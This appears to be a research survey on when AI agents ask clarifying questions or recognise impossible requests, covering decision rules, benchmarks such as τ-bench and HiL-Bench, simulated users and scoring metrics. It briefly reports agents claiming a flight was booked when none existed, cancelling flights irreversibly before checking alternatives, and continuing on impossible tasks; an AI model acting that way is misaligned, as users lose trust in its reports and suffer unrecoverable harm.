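# Whether AI Agents Ask Clarifying Questions and Recognise Requests They Cannot Fulfil

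## Acting, asking, and saying that a request cannot be met

A large language model (LLM) generates text in response to text. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools, such as a browser, a database or a shop's ordering system, to carry out tasks. It picks a step, carries it out, reads the result and picks the next one, until it finishes the task or needs a person. People give agents incomplete instructions, as they do human assistants, and occasionally instructions that nobody could carry out. If an instruction is incomplete, the agent can guess the missing detail, look it up, or ask the user. If an instruction is impossible, the agent can stop and say so, agree on an alternative with the user, or continue anyway and deliver something false or useless.

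*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, divides such a system into the model, its tools, its environment (the files, websites and systems it can reach) and the harness. The harness is the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and determines whether it can message the user. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Two products built on the same model can feel completely different, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. If the harness doesn't let the model message the user during a task, the model can only guess or stop, however good its judgement about when to ask.

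### Returning a shirt

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in simulated everyday apps, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to return the shirt they bought last week and buy it in a larger size. The agent opens the order history and finds two shirts from last week. A wrong guess would return a shirt the user meant to keep, so the agent should ask which one they mean. This is a clarifying question, which asks for information that the task depends on.

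Once the user has answered, the agent checks the stock and finds that the shop has sold out of the larger size. The request is now clear, but the shop cannot fulfil it. The agent has to report this and either ask for a new goal or propose one, such as another size or a refund. A repair is a change that makes the request feasible again and that the user accepts.

In another version of the example, the larger size is in stock but at a higher price. The agent knows which shirt to buy and can buy it, but it should first seek confirmation, meaning approval for an action that is clear but costly or hard to reverse. Sometimes the user has asked in advance to be told about a price rise. Otherwise the agent must judge whether the rise is large enough to matter. Confirmation and clarification are easy to confuse in practice. If an agent asks "Shall I go ahead with the return?" without having settled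 which shirt is meant, the user may say yes without resolving the ambiguity.

The order of the steps also matters. Chen and colleagues note that a user who learns the larger size is out of stock might prefer to keep the old shirt. An agent that returned the shirt before checking the stock can no longer offer that option.

Agents have more ways of handling a gap than asking or silently guessing. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for describing how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes five:

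- asking and waiting for the answer before doing anything that depends on it;
- asking while already supplying the dependent work;
- going ahead on an assumption and flagging it;
- going ahead on an assumption and treating it as established;
- leaving out the part that depends on the missing fact, without explanation.

Flagging an assumption is often the best choice for a draft, because the user can correct the draft after reading it. It helps much less with the shirt, because by the time the user reads that the agent assumed they meant the blue one, that shirt has already gone. Under-asking means guessing when the task needed a question, and over-asking means asking a question the task didn't need.

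### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

An underspecified request leaves out, or states ambiguously, something the agent needs in order to do what the user wants. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test from the data company Scale AI, sorted such gaps into three kinds. Information is missing when the task requires a value that the instructions never give. It is ambiguous when the instructions allow several valid readings, and contradictory when they make demands that cannot all hold. Annotators planted 1,131 gaps of these kinds in 300 programming and database tasks:

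| Kind of gap | Share of gaps | Example from a database task | Example from a programming task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no time limit for "quick" | No value given for a parser to fall back on when it fails |
| Ambiguous | 36% | Select "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies from user to user | Treat part of a version number "appropriately", where several consistent treatments exist |
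| Contradictory | 22% | Report on northern California schools, followed by the names of southern ones | One requirement gives administrators a special privilege and other guidance denies it |

The test's designers chose the mix, so the shares don't indicate how common each kind is among ordinary requests.

All three can occur with the shirt. The request is ambiguous if the order history contains two shirts. A value is missing if the shop sells several larger sizes and the user has not named one. The request contradicts itself if the user asks for a larger size and then names the size they already own. A contradictory request is close to an impossible one, since nobody can meet both demands, but it still counts as a gap in information because the user knows which demand to drop.

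Researchers do not all use these words in the same way. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a method for removing information from well-specified tasks, reserve "underspecification" for requests that an agent cannot fulfil without the absent information. They use "semantic ambiguity" where each reading leads to a complete answer. They also classify gaps by what the instruction fails to settle:

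- the goal ("write the summary", but for whom and how long?);
- a constraint ("a reasonable flight", but within what budget?);
- an input ("the latest dataset", but stored where?);
- the context ("send it to the team", but which team?).

How information is left out of a request can affect whether an agent notices that it is missing. When Pu and colleagues tested different ways of removing information on Gemini 3 Flash, vague wording such as "the file" was particularly misleading and often led to confident wrong assumptions. Deleting the information outright can leave a gap that an agent can notice.

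### Gaps that call for no question

An agent can often find what an instruction leaves out without asking the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that is already in the conversation, information that tools can retrieve, and information that only the user has. Asking a shopper for a size preference they have not stated can be valuable, but asking for a price shown on the product page wastes their time. The paper treats a question as high-value only if the task needs the answer, the conversation does not contain it, tools cannot retrieve it, and the user can supply it. The last condition rules out asking a customer why the shop's returns system has rejected a form, since they are unlikely to know.

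For the shirt, the order number, current size and price paid are all in the user's account, so an agent that asks for them makes the user do its work. The same is true of an agent that asks a customer with a single order to confirm which order they mean, a case that Zhang and colleagues adapted from real runs. They also guard against the opposite mistake, in which an agent treats a fact it has found as a preference the user has stated. Finding a larger size in stock does not show that the user wants to exchange for it. When only the user can decide, finding out what they want through dialogue is called preference elicitation.

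An agent may also ask a question to get permission rather than information. Anthropic describes an agent filing travel expenses when the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, and the expense policy is probably on the company's shared drive, so it asks whether it should fetch the policy. The question is avoidable as a request for information, and is justified only if the user would want to approve opening the drive.

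Looking things up also reveals gaps. The phrase "the shirt I bought last week" suggests a single shirt, and only the order history shows that the user bought two. An agent often has to search before it can tell whether it has anything to ask, and searching is usually safe because reading a record does not change it. Even when only the user can fill a gap, whether a question is worthwhile depends on how much the answer would improve the result and how disruptive the interruption would be.

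### Impossible, forbidden and unknown

An infeasible request is one that an agent cannot satisfy as stated with the tools, permissions and facts at hand. The obstacle may be a fact, such as sold-out stock, or a missing tool. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment task in a system without a working payment tool. The agent may still have every related tool, so it can keep working for a long time. Continuing with a task that cannot be completed, instead of stopping, is called false continuation. In the payment example, stopping early cut the cost of the run by more than a factor of ten.

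*Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024) used an earlier definition, which counted a task as infeasible if it required skills beyond the model's capabilities. Fewer tasks are infeasible in this sense as models improve. No model could complete the tasks with the sold-out shirt or the missing payment tool, so better models do not remove this newer kind of infeasibility, although they may recognise it sooner.

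Refusing a harmful request differs from recognising that a request cannot be met. An agent that declines to write a fraudulent email is able to write it, but declines because of the user's goal. With the sold-out shirt, the goal is fine, and the user would welcome help in reaching something close to it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety tests measure whether models refuse malicious goals and do not address when an agent should abandon a well-meant task halfway through. It counts both explicit refusals and requests for clarification as abstention, so a good score on its test does not by itself show whether an agent asks or merely stops.

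Not knowing a fact is also different from being unable to fulfil a request. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or outdated information. Some of the questions are underspecified, so the subject overlaps with clarification, but the model only has to answer or abstain, and the worst outcome is a wrong answer. An agent can look up a fact it doesn't know and then fulfil the request. It can also know everything relevant, including that the shop has no larger shirts, and still be unable to do what the user asked.

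### What a wrong guess costs

If a chatbot misreads a question, the user sees the mistake in the reply and corrects it in the next message. An agent, however, bases its later steps on its guess. If it picks the wrong shirt to return, it prints a label for that shirt, requests a refund for it and orders a replacement in the wrong size, and each step can finish without an error. Anthropic's engineers write that agents' mistakes can "propagate and compound". The agent's final message is a poor safeguard, because the agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

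Some actions are also hard to undo, a danger that *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) cites in arguing that agents should ask questions before calling tools. Liu and colleagues saw this happen when leading models were asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The models cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, and then told the user, accurately but too late to help, since the user now had no flight. Of the 541 tools in their test, 176 change the state of the world rather than look up or verify information, and unresolved doubt matters most before an agent uses one of these.

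Clarifying questions also have greater drawbacks in long agent workflows than in chats. A chat user is at the screen waiting for a reply, but during a workflow of dozens or hundreds of steps, the user has turned to something else. Pu and colleagues identify three drawbacks of calling the user back: the interruption, the delay to the work, and the loss of trust if the questions keep coming. The move from chatbots to agents is therefore not simply a reason to ask more questions.

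Irreversibility deserves more weight in some kinds of work than in others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's own systems. According to Digital Watch's summary of the study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most of the agents' actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences. Software engineering dominated the sample, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Mistakes are harder to undo when an agent sends letters or moves money. In its Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI directs the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask as appropriate.

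### Early history

Research on clarifying questions began with tasks in which a computer only had to find text. In 2017 and 2018 researchers studied the clarifying questions that people asked one another on the Stack Exchange advice sites, and work on search engines followed. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) set up a competition called ClariQ, in which entrants had to score from 1 to 4 how much a search request needed clarification, and then pick the best question to ask. For "What is Fickle Creek Farm", a system might ask whether the user wanted the farm's location, and learn that they wanted to know where to buy its products. In the same year, *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that over half the questions it sampled from Google searches were ambiguous, often in ways that became clear only after some reading on Wikipedia. For instance, the question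 of when the first Harry Potter film came out has two answers, 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for cinemas. *AmbigQA* listed every answer with the reading it fitted, explicitly to avoid prolonging the search with questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) later explored asking instead. Listing every answer works when the extra answers do no harm, but an agent asked to return a shirt cannot sensibly return both of the shirts that the user might mean.

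Early tests of tool-using agents mostly gave the agent all the information at the start, so it had little need to ask questions. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) instead had the agent get the details from a simulated customer, played by a language model. The agent had database tools, a written company policy, and 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, and the agent has to say so and propose cancelling and rebooking. In mid-2024, GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. The scoring compared the final database with the single correct outcome and checked that the agent had told the customer the required facts. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could therefore process a return without the confirmation the policy required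 and still get full marks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a 2025 successor, τ²-bench, which added telephone support tasks in which the customer can also use tools. Later tests were larger. A comparison in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) lists 28 tools for the original τ-bench and 618 for a test from 2026.

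## When a question is worth asking

Suppose a user asks an agent to return a shirt, and last week's orders include a blue one and a white one. The agent can use either of two rules from decision theory to choose between asking which shirt to return and returning the likelier one. Under the value-of-information rule, it weighs the expected harm of a mistake against the burden of asking. Under the shared-action rule, it ignores which answer is likelier and looks for an action that would be right whatever the user answered.

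### Weighing a mistake against an interruption

The value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the agent learns the answer before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask, traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956 and the decision theorist Ronald Howard in 1966. Microsoft had applied it to office software by 1999, when Horvitz described the research program LookOut in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut scanned the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the benefits and harms of acting, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

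Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for an agent based on a language model. The agent has a belief b, which assigns a probability b(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want. U(θ, a) is the utility of action a if the user wants θ. If the agent acts at once, the best result it can expect is

V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

If it first asks a question q, it can revise its belief after hearing the answer y and choose again. The value of the question is the average improvement over the possible answers:

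VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b after answer y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts.

In the shirt example, suppose the user loses 10 from a wrong return and 2 from a question, in whatever units the user cares about. If the agent is 70% confident that the user means the blue shirt, returning it loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. A clear answer would prevent that loss, and asking loses only 2, so the agent should ask. At 90% confidence, guessing loses only 1 on average, so the agent should act without asking. The break-even point is 80%. More generally, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − c/L, where c is the loss from asking and L is the loss from a wrong guess.

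| Loss from a wrong return | Cost of the question | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 50 | 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 2 | 33%, so never with two shirts, as the likelier one has at least 50% |

No single confidence threshold suits all these cases, which is Dong and colleagues' main objection to agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a preset level. The last row could describe a shop that lets the user cancel a return with one message. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such corrections by including what the agent would learn from the user's reaction to a wrong action. When mistakes are easy to correct, acting first is often the most efficient way to find out what the user wants. An agent that flags an assumption in a draft is also acting first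 and letting the user correct it.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a question. If the two shirts are identical in colour, size and price, the user's answer would remove all of the agent's doubt about which one they mean without improving the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this objection to choosing questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses information gain as a training reward.

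A question is also more useful when its answer separates the possibilities well, so "Shall I go ahead with the return?" is useless if the user would say yes in either case. Even a good question is less useful if the user may misread it. If one answer in ten points to the wrong shirt, an agent that starts at 70% confidence and follows the answer will still return the wrong shirt 10% of the time, for an average loss of 1. Asking then reduces the average loss by 2 instead of 3, which exactly offsets the penalty for asking.

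If researchers can write a whole decision as an optimisation problem, software can calculate the value of an answer exactly. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) does this in a test called Ask2Decide. A solver computes the harm that could follow from leaving each fact hidden, so no human annotator has to judge whether a question was worth asking.

### Looking for an action that suits every case

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, a study from October 2026, use a rule that needs no probabilities. Let Γ(p, f, C) be the set of acceptable actions when the user's complete preferences are p, the objective is f and the hard requirements are C. The objective is the principle for choosing among options, such as keeping the least satisfied person as happy as possible. If a preference is missing, the agent considers every complete set of preferences that fits what it knows, and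 takes the actions that are acceptable under all of them:

R = ∩ Γ(p, f, C), over every complete p consistent with the known preferences

What the agent should do depends on these sets:

- If R contains any action, the agent takes one.
- If R is empty but every Γ contains something, the agent asks for the preference that separates the cases.
- If the requirements rule out every action, the agent proposes the cheapest permitted repair, together with an action that is valid after it.

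If the objective is unsettled and the preferences are known, the intersection runs over the possible objectives instead.

In one of the study's examples, four people are choosing among four apartments and have agreed to minimise the worst rank that anyone gives the chosen apartment. Apartment 1 wins because everyone ranks it third or higher, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. If the agent doesn't know whether the first person prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3, it doesn't need to ask, because apartment 1 wins either way. If it instead doesn't know whether that person prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, it does need to ask, because whichever of the two the person likes less is their last choice, and the other wins. The request omits one comparison by the same person in both cases, but only the second requires a question.

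Li and colleagues built six separate tasks from this household, in three pairs:

| What varies | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | First resident's order of apartments 1 and 3 unknown | Choose apartment 1 |
| Preference | First resident's order of apartments 1 and 2 unknown | Ask that resident to compare them |
| Objective | Either the lowest total of ranks or the most first choices | Choose apartment 4, which wins on both |
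| Objective | The same two, or the best worst rank | Ask which objective applies |
| Requirements | Rent up to 10,000 and commute up to 18 minutes | Choose apartment 3 |
| Requirements | Rent up to 7,000 and commute up to 18 minutes | Propose raising one limit |

In the fourth task, two of the three objectives favour apartment 4. The agent still has to ask, because nobody has agreed to choose the apartment that most objectives favour.

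In the last task, the household can raise the rent limit to 10,000 and take apartment 3, or raise the commute limit to 52 minutes and take apartment 4. The test accepts both as "cheapest" because each changes a single limit. Real residents would probably care a great deal whether they paid 3,000 more in rent or travelled 34 minutes longer, so an agent advising them would have to present both options or find out which they preferred.

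### Where the rules disagree

Returning either shirt is acceptable only if the user meant that one. Neither return is acceptable in both cases, so under the shared-action rule the agent should ask even when it is 99.9% sure which shirt the user meant. Under the value-of-information rule, with the figures above, it should ask at 70% and act without asking at 90%.

If "acceptable" means "best available", as it does in most of Li and colleagues' tasks, the two rules disagree only when an agent would ask under the shared-action rule but act under the value-of-information rule. If one action is best in every possible case, no answer could lead to a better one, so the value of information is zero and the agent should act under both rules. If no action is best in every case, a full answer has some value, however small. The shared-action rule therefore gives the same decisions as the value-of-information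 rule would if there were no penalty for asking. This makes it a reasonable approximation when a mistake would be disastrous. With a loss of 1,000 for a mistake and a penalty of 2 for asking, an agent following the value-of-information rule would need 99.8% confidence to act without asking, and few agents could justify that much confidence about an ambiguous request. When the stakes are low, the shared-action rule produces many questions that users would rather not answer.

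Both rules can also apply to the next step instead of the whole task. Checking whether the shop has larger sizes is useful whichever shirt the user meant, so the agent can do that before asking anything. If both shirts have sold out in larger sizes, it no longer matters which one the user meant to exchange, and the agent needs to report that neither is available. The shared-action rule has a branch for this case, but the value-of-information calculation includes a repair only if someone has listed it among the possible actions.

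### Testing models on the shared-action rule

Li and colleagues tested language models on four kinds of problem: assigning objects to people, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments, and stable matching, which means pairing the members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The problems had four, six or eight participants. The main comparison used 4,320 prompts in 720 groups of six, built like the apartment example, so half the tasks called for action and half for a question or a repair. Exact solvers determined the right decision for each task, and fixed programs, rather than a language model, checked the replies.

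Pairing the tasks guards against a strategy of never acting. A model that used this strategy could pass every task that needed a question or a repair, but it would not pass both tasks in any pair.

| Model | Correct decisions | Both decisions in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.57% | 85.56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.50% | 83.01% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 87.25% | 76.39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.54% | 70.37% |

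Astra's pair score is almost exactly what its accuracy on the two halves would produce if successes were independent (85.28%). It is a stricter measure of the same performance and doesn't show a separate weakness.

Most errors were needless interventions. Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks where it should have acted, and Claude-5-Sonnet made 468 of its 551 on such tasks. Astra was right on 99% of the tasks that needed a question or a repair, and on 86% of those that needed action.

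Many of these errors were failures to find a solution that existed, rather than unnecessary questions. The published scores imply that 131 of Astra's 303 errors came on tasks where an action met every requirement and no preference or objective was missing. Another 123 involved an unsettled objective, and only 49 involved a missing preference.

The difficulty of the calculation probably also explains some of the rest. To see that a question is unnecessary, a model has to solve the problem under each possibility and compare the results, and all the models did worse on object assignment and stable matching than on meetings and apartments. A smaller experiment with Claude-5-Sonnet suggests another cause. Li and colleagues gave it the acceptable actions for each case, so it only had to check whether the lists had an action in common. It answered 451 of 480 tasks correctly. All 29 errors came from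 one set of 30 tasks in which the lists shared several actions, and Claude asked for a preference when it could have picked any of the shared actions.

Tests of agents on long tasks have mostly found that they ask too few questions, not too many. Li and colleagues' prompts made asking much easier to consider, because they stated which comparison was missing and listed asking among the four permitted responses. A model working through a real order history has to notice that information is missing before it can ask.

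### How the answer format changed the decisions

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues used 540 new pairs of tasks. They matched the tasks in each pair on selected surface features, such as the list of possible objectives, so that those features could not reveal the answer. Each model answered every task twice, once with the original instructions and once with an added exact description of the required reply, which listed the permitted decisions and the form of each field. For example, a question about preferences had to name the person and the two options to compare.

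With this addition, the share of pairs in which Astra made both decisions correctly rose from 76.67% to 98.33%. The share rose from 77.41% to 87.22% for Claude-5-Sonnet and from 90.93% to 96.67% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Astra's gain came mostly from pairs about missing preferences, where it went from 79 correct out of 180 to 176. It had already gotten every pair about requirements right.

The improvement came from changes in Astra's decisions, with 142 going from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Tidier formatting cannot explain it, since the checking program could read all but one of the original replies. A likelier explanation is that a precise description of the reply also guides the reasoning behind it. An experiment on 1,080 of the main pairs supports this. Astra scored 85.74% with the original instructions, 89.17% with the exact format, and 95.19% when it also had to supply evidence,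 such as an acceptable action under each possible objective. To write that evidence, the model must do most of the reasoning that the shared-action rule requires. By contrast, a reminder that asking and relaxing were available options barely helped, raising Astra's accuracy from 94.81% to 95.19%.

The format's largest gain for Astra was more than 21 points, on the new pairs. On the main tasks, the exact format alone added about three points, and it slightly lowered accuracy on tasks about requirements. Still, a score on this kind of test depends on the instructions as well as the model. A developer who sees an agent ask needless questions might try rewriting the reply format before concluding that the model has poor judgement.

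The wording matters even more for the repair results. In the main comparison, Astra correctly chose to propose a repair in all 720 tasks that needed one, yet none of its 720 replies passed the full check. The checker required the repair in one field and the resulting action, such as the apartment to rent, in another. The original instructions required an action only "when applicable" and did not consistently state that a repair needed one. Every reply left the action field empty or omitted it, and some put the action elsewhere. Once the instructions stated the requirement explicitly, the share of all Astra's replies that were fully correct rose from 50.79% to 94.40%.

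The zero reveals little about ability, as a follow-up showed. Li and colleagues let the models ask their question or propose their repair, receive feedback, and then give a final action. Astra completed 535 of the 540 tasks. Gemini completed only six, because the checker rejected the formatting marks around 501 of its first replies and ended those tasks before any feedback.

### What a real agent would have to know

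The shirt calculation assumed a probability of 70% or 90%, which an agent would have to estimate. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, state their own probabilities and checked the results. The estimates were reasonably accurate in an animal-guessing game and less so in medical diagnosis. An agent that reports 90% confidence in cases where it is right only 70% of the time will return the shirt without asking and lose 3 on average, instead of the 2 it would lose by asking. Probabilities can also be read from the model's internal scores for pieces of text, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that typos and text length often shift those scores.

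The burden a question places on the user is just as uncertain. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty and concede that real mental effort is harder to model. A tenth question probably annoys a user more than the first. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research from the 2000s which found that the harm from office interruptions depends on their timing. In the shirt example, if the penalty for asking is 0.5 instead of 2, the agent should ask even at 90% confidence. Only the user can say which figure is right, and the agent would have to interrupt them again to find out.

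Both methods also look only one question ahead, so they can miss the value of questions that are useful only together. Suppose an exchange is worth making only if the user accepts another colour and can also wait a month. Either answer alone might leave the agent's best choice unchanged, so each question appears worthless, although the two answers together would determine whether to make the exchange.

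The shared-action rule doesn't require estimates of probabilities or the burden of asking, but it depends on a complete list of possibilities. In Li and colleagues' preference tasks there were always exactly two, because the request left out a single comparison. Real requests have no such list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say it is infeasible to list every possible intention, and have a language model propose a handful of guesses instead. If the guesses omit what the user wants, either rule can lead the agent to act with misplaced confidence. Li and colleagues also varied only one source of doubt at a time, so the shared-action rule does not settle what to do first when a preference is missing and the requirements conflict.

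The shared-action rule has the opposite problem when the agent considers more possible readings. The user might have meant a shirt that their partner ordered from another account, or might have confused last week with last month. If the agent allows for every such reading, hardly any action will suit them all, and it will have to ask about almost everything. To avoid this, it must judge how probable the readings are and dismiss those that are too far-fetched.

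A third approach, minimax regret, uses losses but not probabilities. The agent picks the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. With the shirts, guessing can lose 10 and asking loses 2, so the agent asks however confident it is. If a wrong guess could lose only 1, it would act without asking. This avoids the shared-action rule's needless questions about trivial matters, but a single far-fetched reading with a large loss can still make the agent ask.

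## How asking is tested and scored

To test whether an agent notices missing information by itself, researchers usually remove a detail from a task that agents can already do and give that detail to a simulated user, normally another language model, which answers the agent's questions. A low score may mean that the agent has poor judgement, but it can also result from a flaw in how the task was altered or from a simulated user that behaves unlike a real customer.

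### Making a gap that matters

Suppose the full request is "Return the blue shirt I bought last week and order it in a large." A researcher could turn it into a test of asking as follows:

1. Check that agents complete the full version reliably.
2. Delete or blur a detail, for example by changing "the blue shirt" to "the shirt" when the account also contains a white one.
3. Run agents on the altered request with nobody to ask, and check that they now fail.
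4. Restore the detail and check that they succeed again. This control run, in which the agent gets everything it would otherwise have to ask for, is called the full-information condition.
5. Give the detail to the simulated user and let the agent ask for it.

The test needs a run in which there is nobody to ask, to exclude gaps that agents can fill from context. It also needs a full-information run, to exclude tasks that are too hard for agents even with nothing missing.

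Pu and colleagues automated most of this. A language model picks out the details in a request and rates each 0, 0.5 or 1 on both how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability), so a vital detail that is obvious from context scores zero. The researchers then check these ratings with repeated trial runs. The gap is "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed and the results vary, and "benign" if every run succeeds.

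Some deletions produce a different task instead of an incomplete one. If a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, it becomes a complete request for all users. An agent that correctly fulfilled the new request would fail the original scoring. Of 233 altered workplace tasks, Pu and colleagues discarded 18 that had become new tasks. Of the rest, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. Their final set of 285 tasks includes 70 benign ones, for which a question is probably unnecessary. The three labels depend on the models used in the trial runs, and a stronger model might fill a gap that those models could not.

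In HiL-Bench (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), human annotators instead planted three to five gaps in each task. A task qualified only if the reference models passed it at most 5% of the time with nobody to ask, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given every answer. Each gap also needed a single exact answer that the agent could neither find in its files nor guess. For example, annotators could not hide the number of times a program should retry if the answer was three, because an experienced programmer would guess that.

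These rules make failures easy to interpret, but they also make the gaps tidier than those in real requests, where users often have no exact answer ready. Every HiL-Bench task also contains several gaps, so the benchmark includes no tasks where the agent should ask nothing.

### Who answers the questions

Simulated users differ in how freely they can reply. If a request doesn't say which shirt the user means or whether another colour would do, an agent might ask about both in one message.

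| Simulated user | Likely reply to the two-part question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | Answers both parts in its own words, and perhaps mentions the size too | Gives away details the agent never asked for |
| Scripted | Supplies whichever prepared facts its rules allow at that point | Copes badly with questions the script did not foresee |
| Restricted to a list of known answers | Answers one part, so the agent has to ask again about the other | Rejects sensible questions that nobody listed |

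A free-form user is a language model given the facts of the case and told to play the customer, as in τ-bench. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal assistants, notes that this model needs enough information to hold a realistic conversation, but that the task becomes trivial if the model accidentally reveals that information. The test therefore uses predefined replies when an agent asks for more information.

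Scripts vary in strictness. In *RealCLI* (2026), which tests agents on the command line, a language model plays the user but follows a guide that fixes when it may release each piece of information. The model must reproduce certain test messages word for word and may not do the agent's work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents in business workflows, replays the opening request exactly. The user's later replies can contain only facts from the task notes or the conversation, with names, dates and numbers copied character for character.

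HiL-Bench restricts its simulated user the most. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the agent's question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". In Pu and colleagues' tests, the simulated user answers questions about the removed details and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else.

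Simulated users that reveal information too early are a particular problem for tests of asking, because an agent needs no judgement to use a detail that the user volunteers. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed (GPT-5.5) over 375 business tasks and changed only the model playing the user. The agent's average score moved by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked. When this happened, the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation, but the success score barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at success would not have noticed that the task had changed.

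Some tests add a second check on each of the simulated user's messages before the agent sees it. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a programming test, human raters found no fault with the simulated user in 97.5% of conversations when a model revised its messages and 82.5% without revision. The raters judged whether the simulated user kept to its goal, the facts and its limits, but not whether it wrote like a person.

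### Counting gaps and questions

Elfeki and colleagues score asking with two fractions. Question recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and question precision is the share of its questions that targeted a gap:

Recall = gaps asked about ÷ all gaps

Precision = useful questions ÷ all questions

They combine the two into a score called Ask-F1, the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

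Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In their example, a task has five gaps and an agent asks fifty questions, four of which are useful, each about a different gap. Recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 80% and precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%. On recall alone the two agents would tie, although one asked its user 45 more questions.

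Precision has the opposite fault, since good questions can lower it. If an agent asks whether it may overwrite a file and no annotator thought of that, the question counts as irrelevant. The same happens to a broad question that a helpful colleague would have answered. A single question that covers two gaps gets credit for only one. Even a question about a listed gap may be rejected. Elfeki and colleagues found that the model rejected 9% of the questions that human labellers had marked as relevant. Precision is also too lenient on repeated questions. As defined, it counts every question that targets a gap, so an agent could ask the same useful question ten times and keep a perfect score.

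Scoring by task success avoids these problems but gives full marks for a lucky guess. An agent that chooses at random between two shirts will be right half the time, and a correct guess scores the same as a correct choice made after asking. HiL-Bench and the tests by Pu and colleagues also report pass@3, which measures whether at least one of three attempts succeeds. The guessing agent would pass that measure seven times in eight. HiL-Bench largely prevents this by banning guessable answers, but a test whose ambiguities have only two possible answers would still reward guessing.

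Pu and colleagues' measure, gain per question, links asking to results:

Gain per question = (score with a user to ask − score without one) ÷ number of questions asked

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, asked 186 questions in one set of tasks and gained 23.3 points of partial credit, or 0.13 points per question. This per-question figure divides an average score by the total number of questions, so it would roughly halve for an agent that behaved identically on a test with twice as many tasks. It is therefore meaningful only for comparisons within the same test.

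Those comparisons can be noisy too. On the programming tasks, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions, yet its partial-credit score was 7 points higher when it was allowed to ask. Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.9 points on the same tasks with very few questions, which gave it the highest partial-credit gain per question in the comparison (0.15). Since Gemini gained more without asking anything, Sonnet's questions may have contributed little to its gain.

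None of these measures covers requests that nobody can fulfil. Tests of such requests use the false continue rate, which is the share of impossible tasks on which the agent continues anyway.

### When a good conversation is not a completed task

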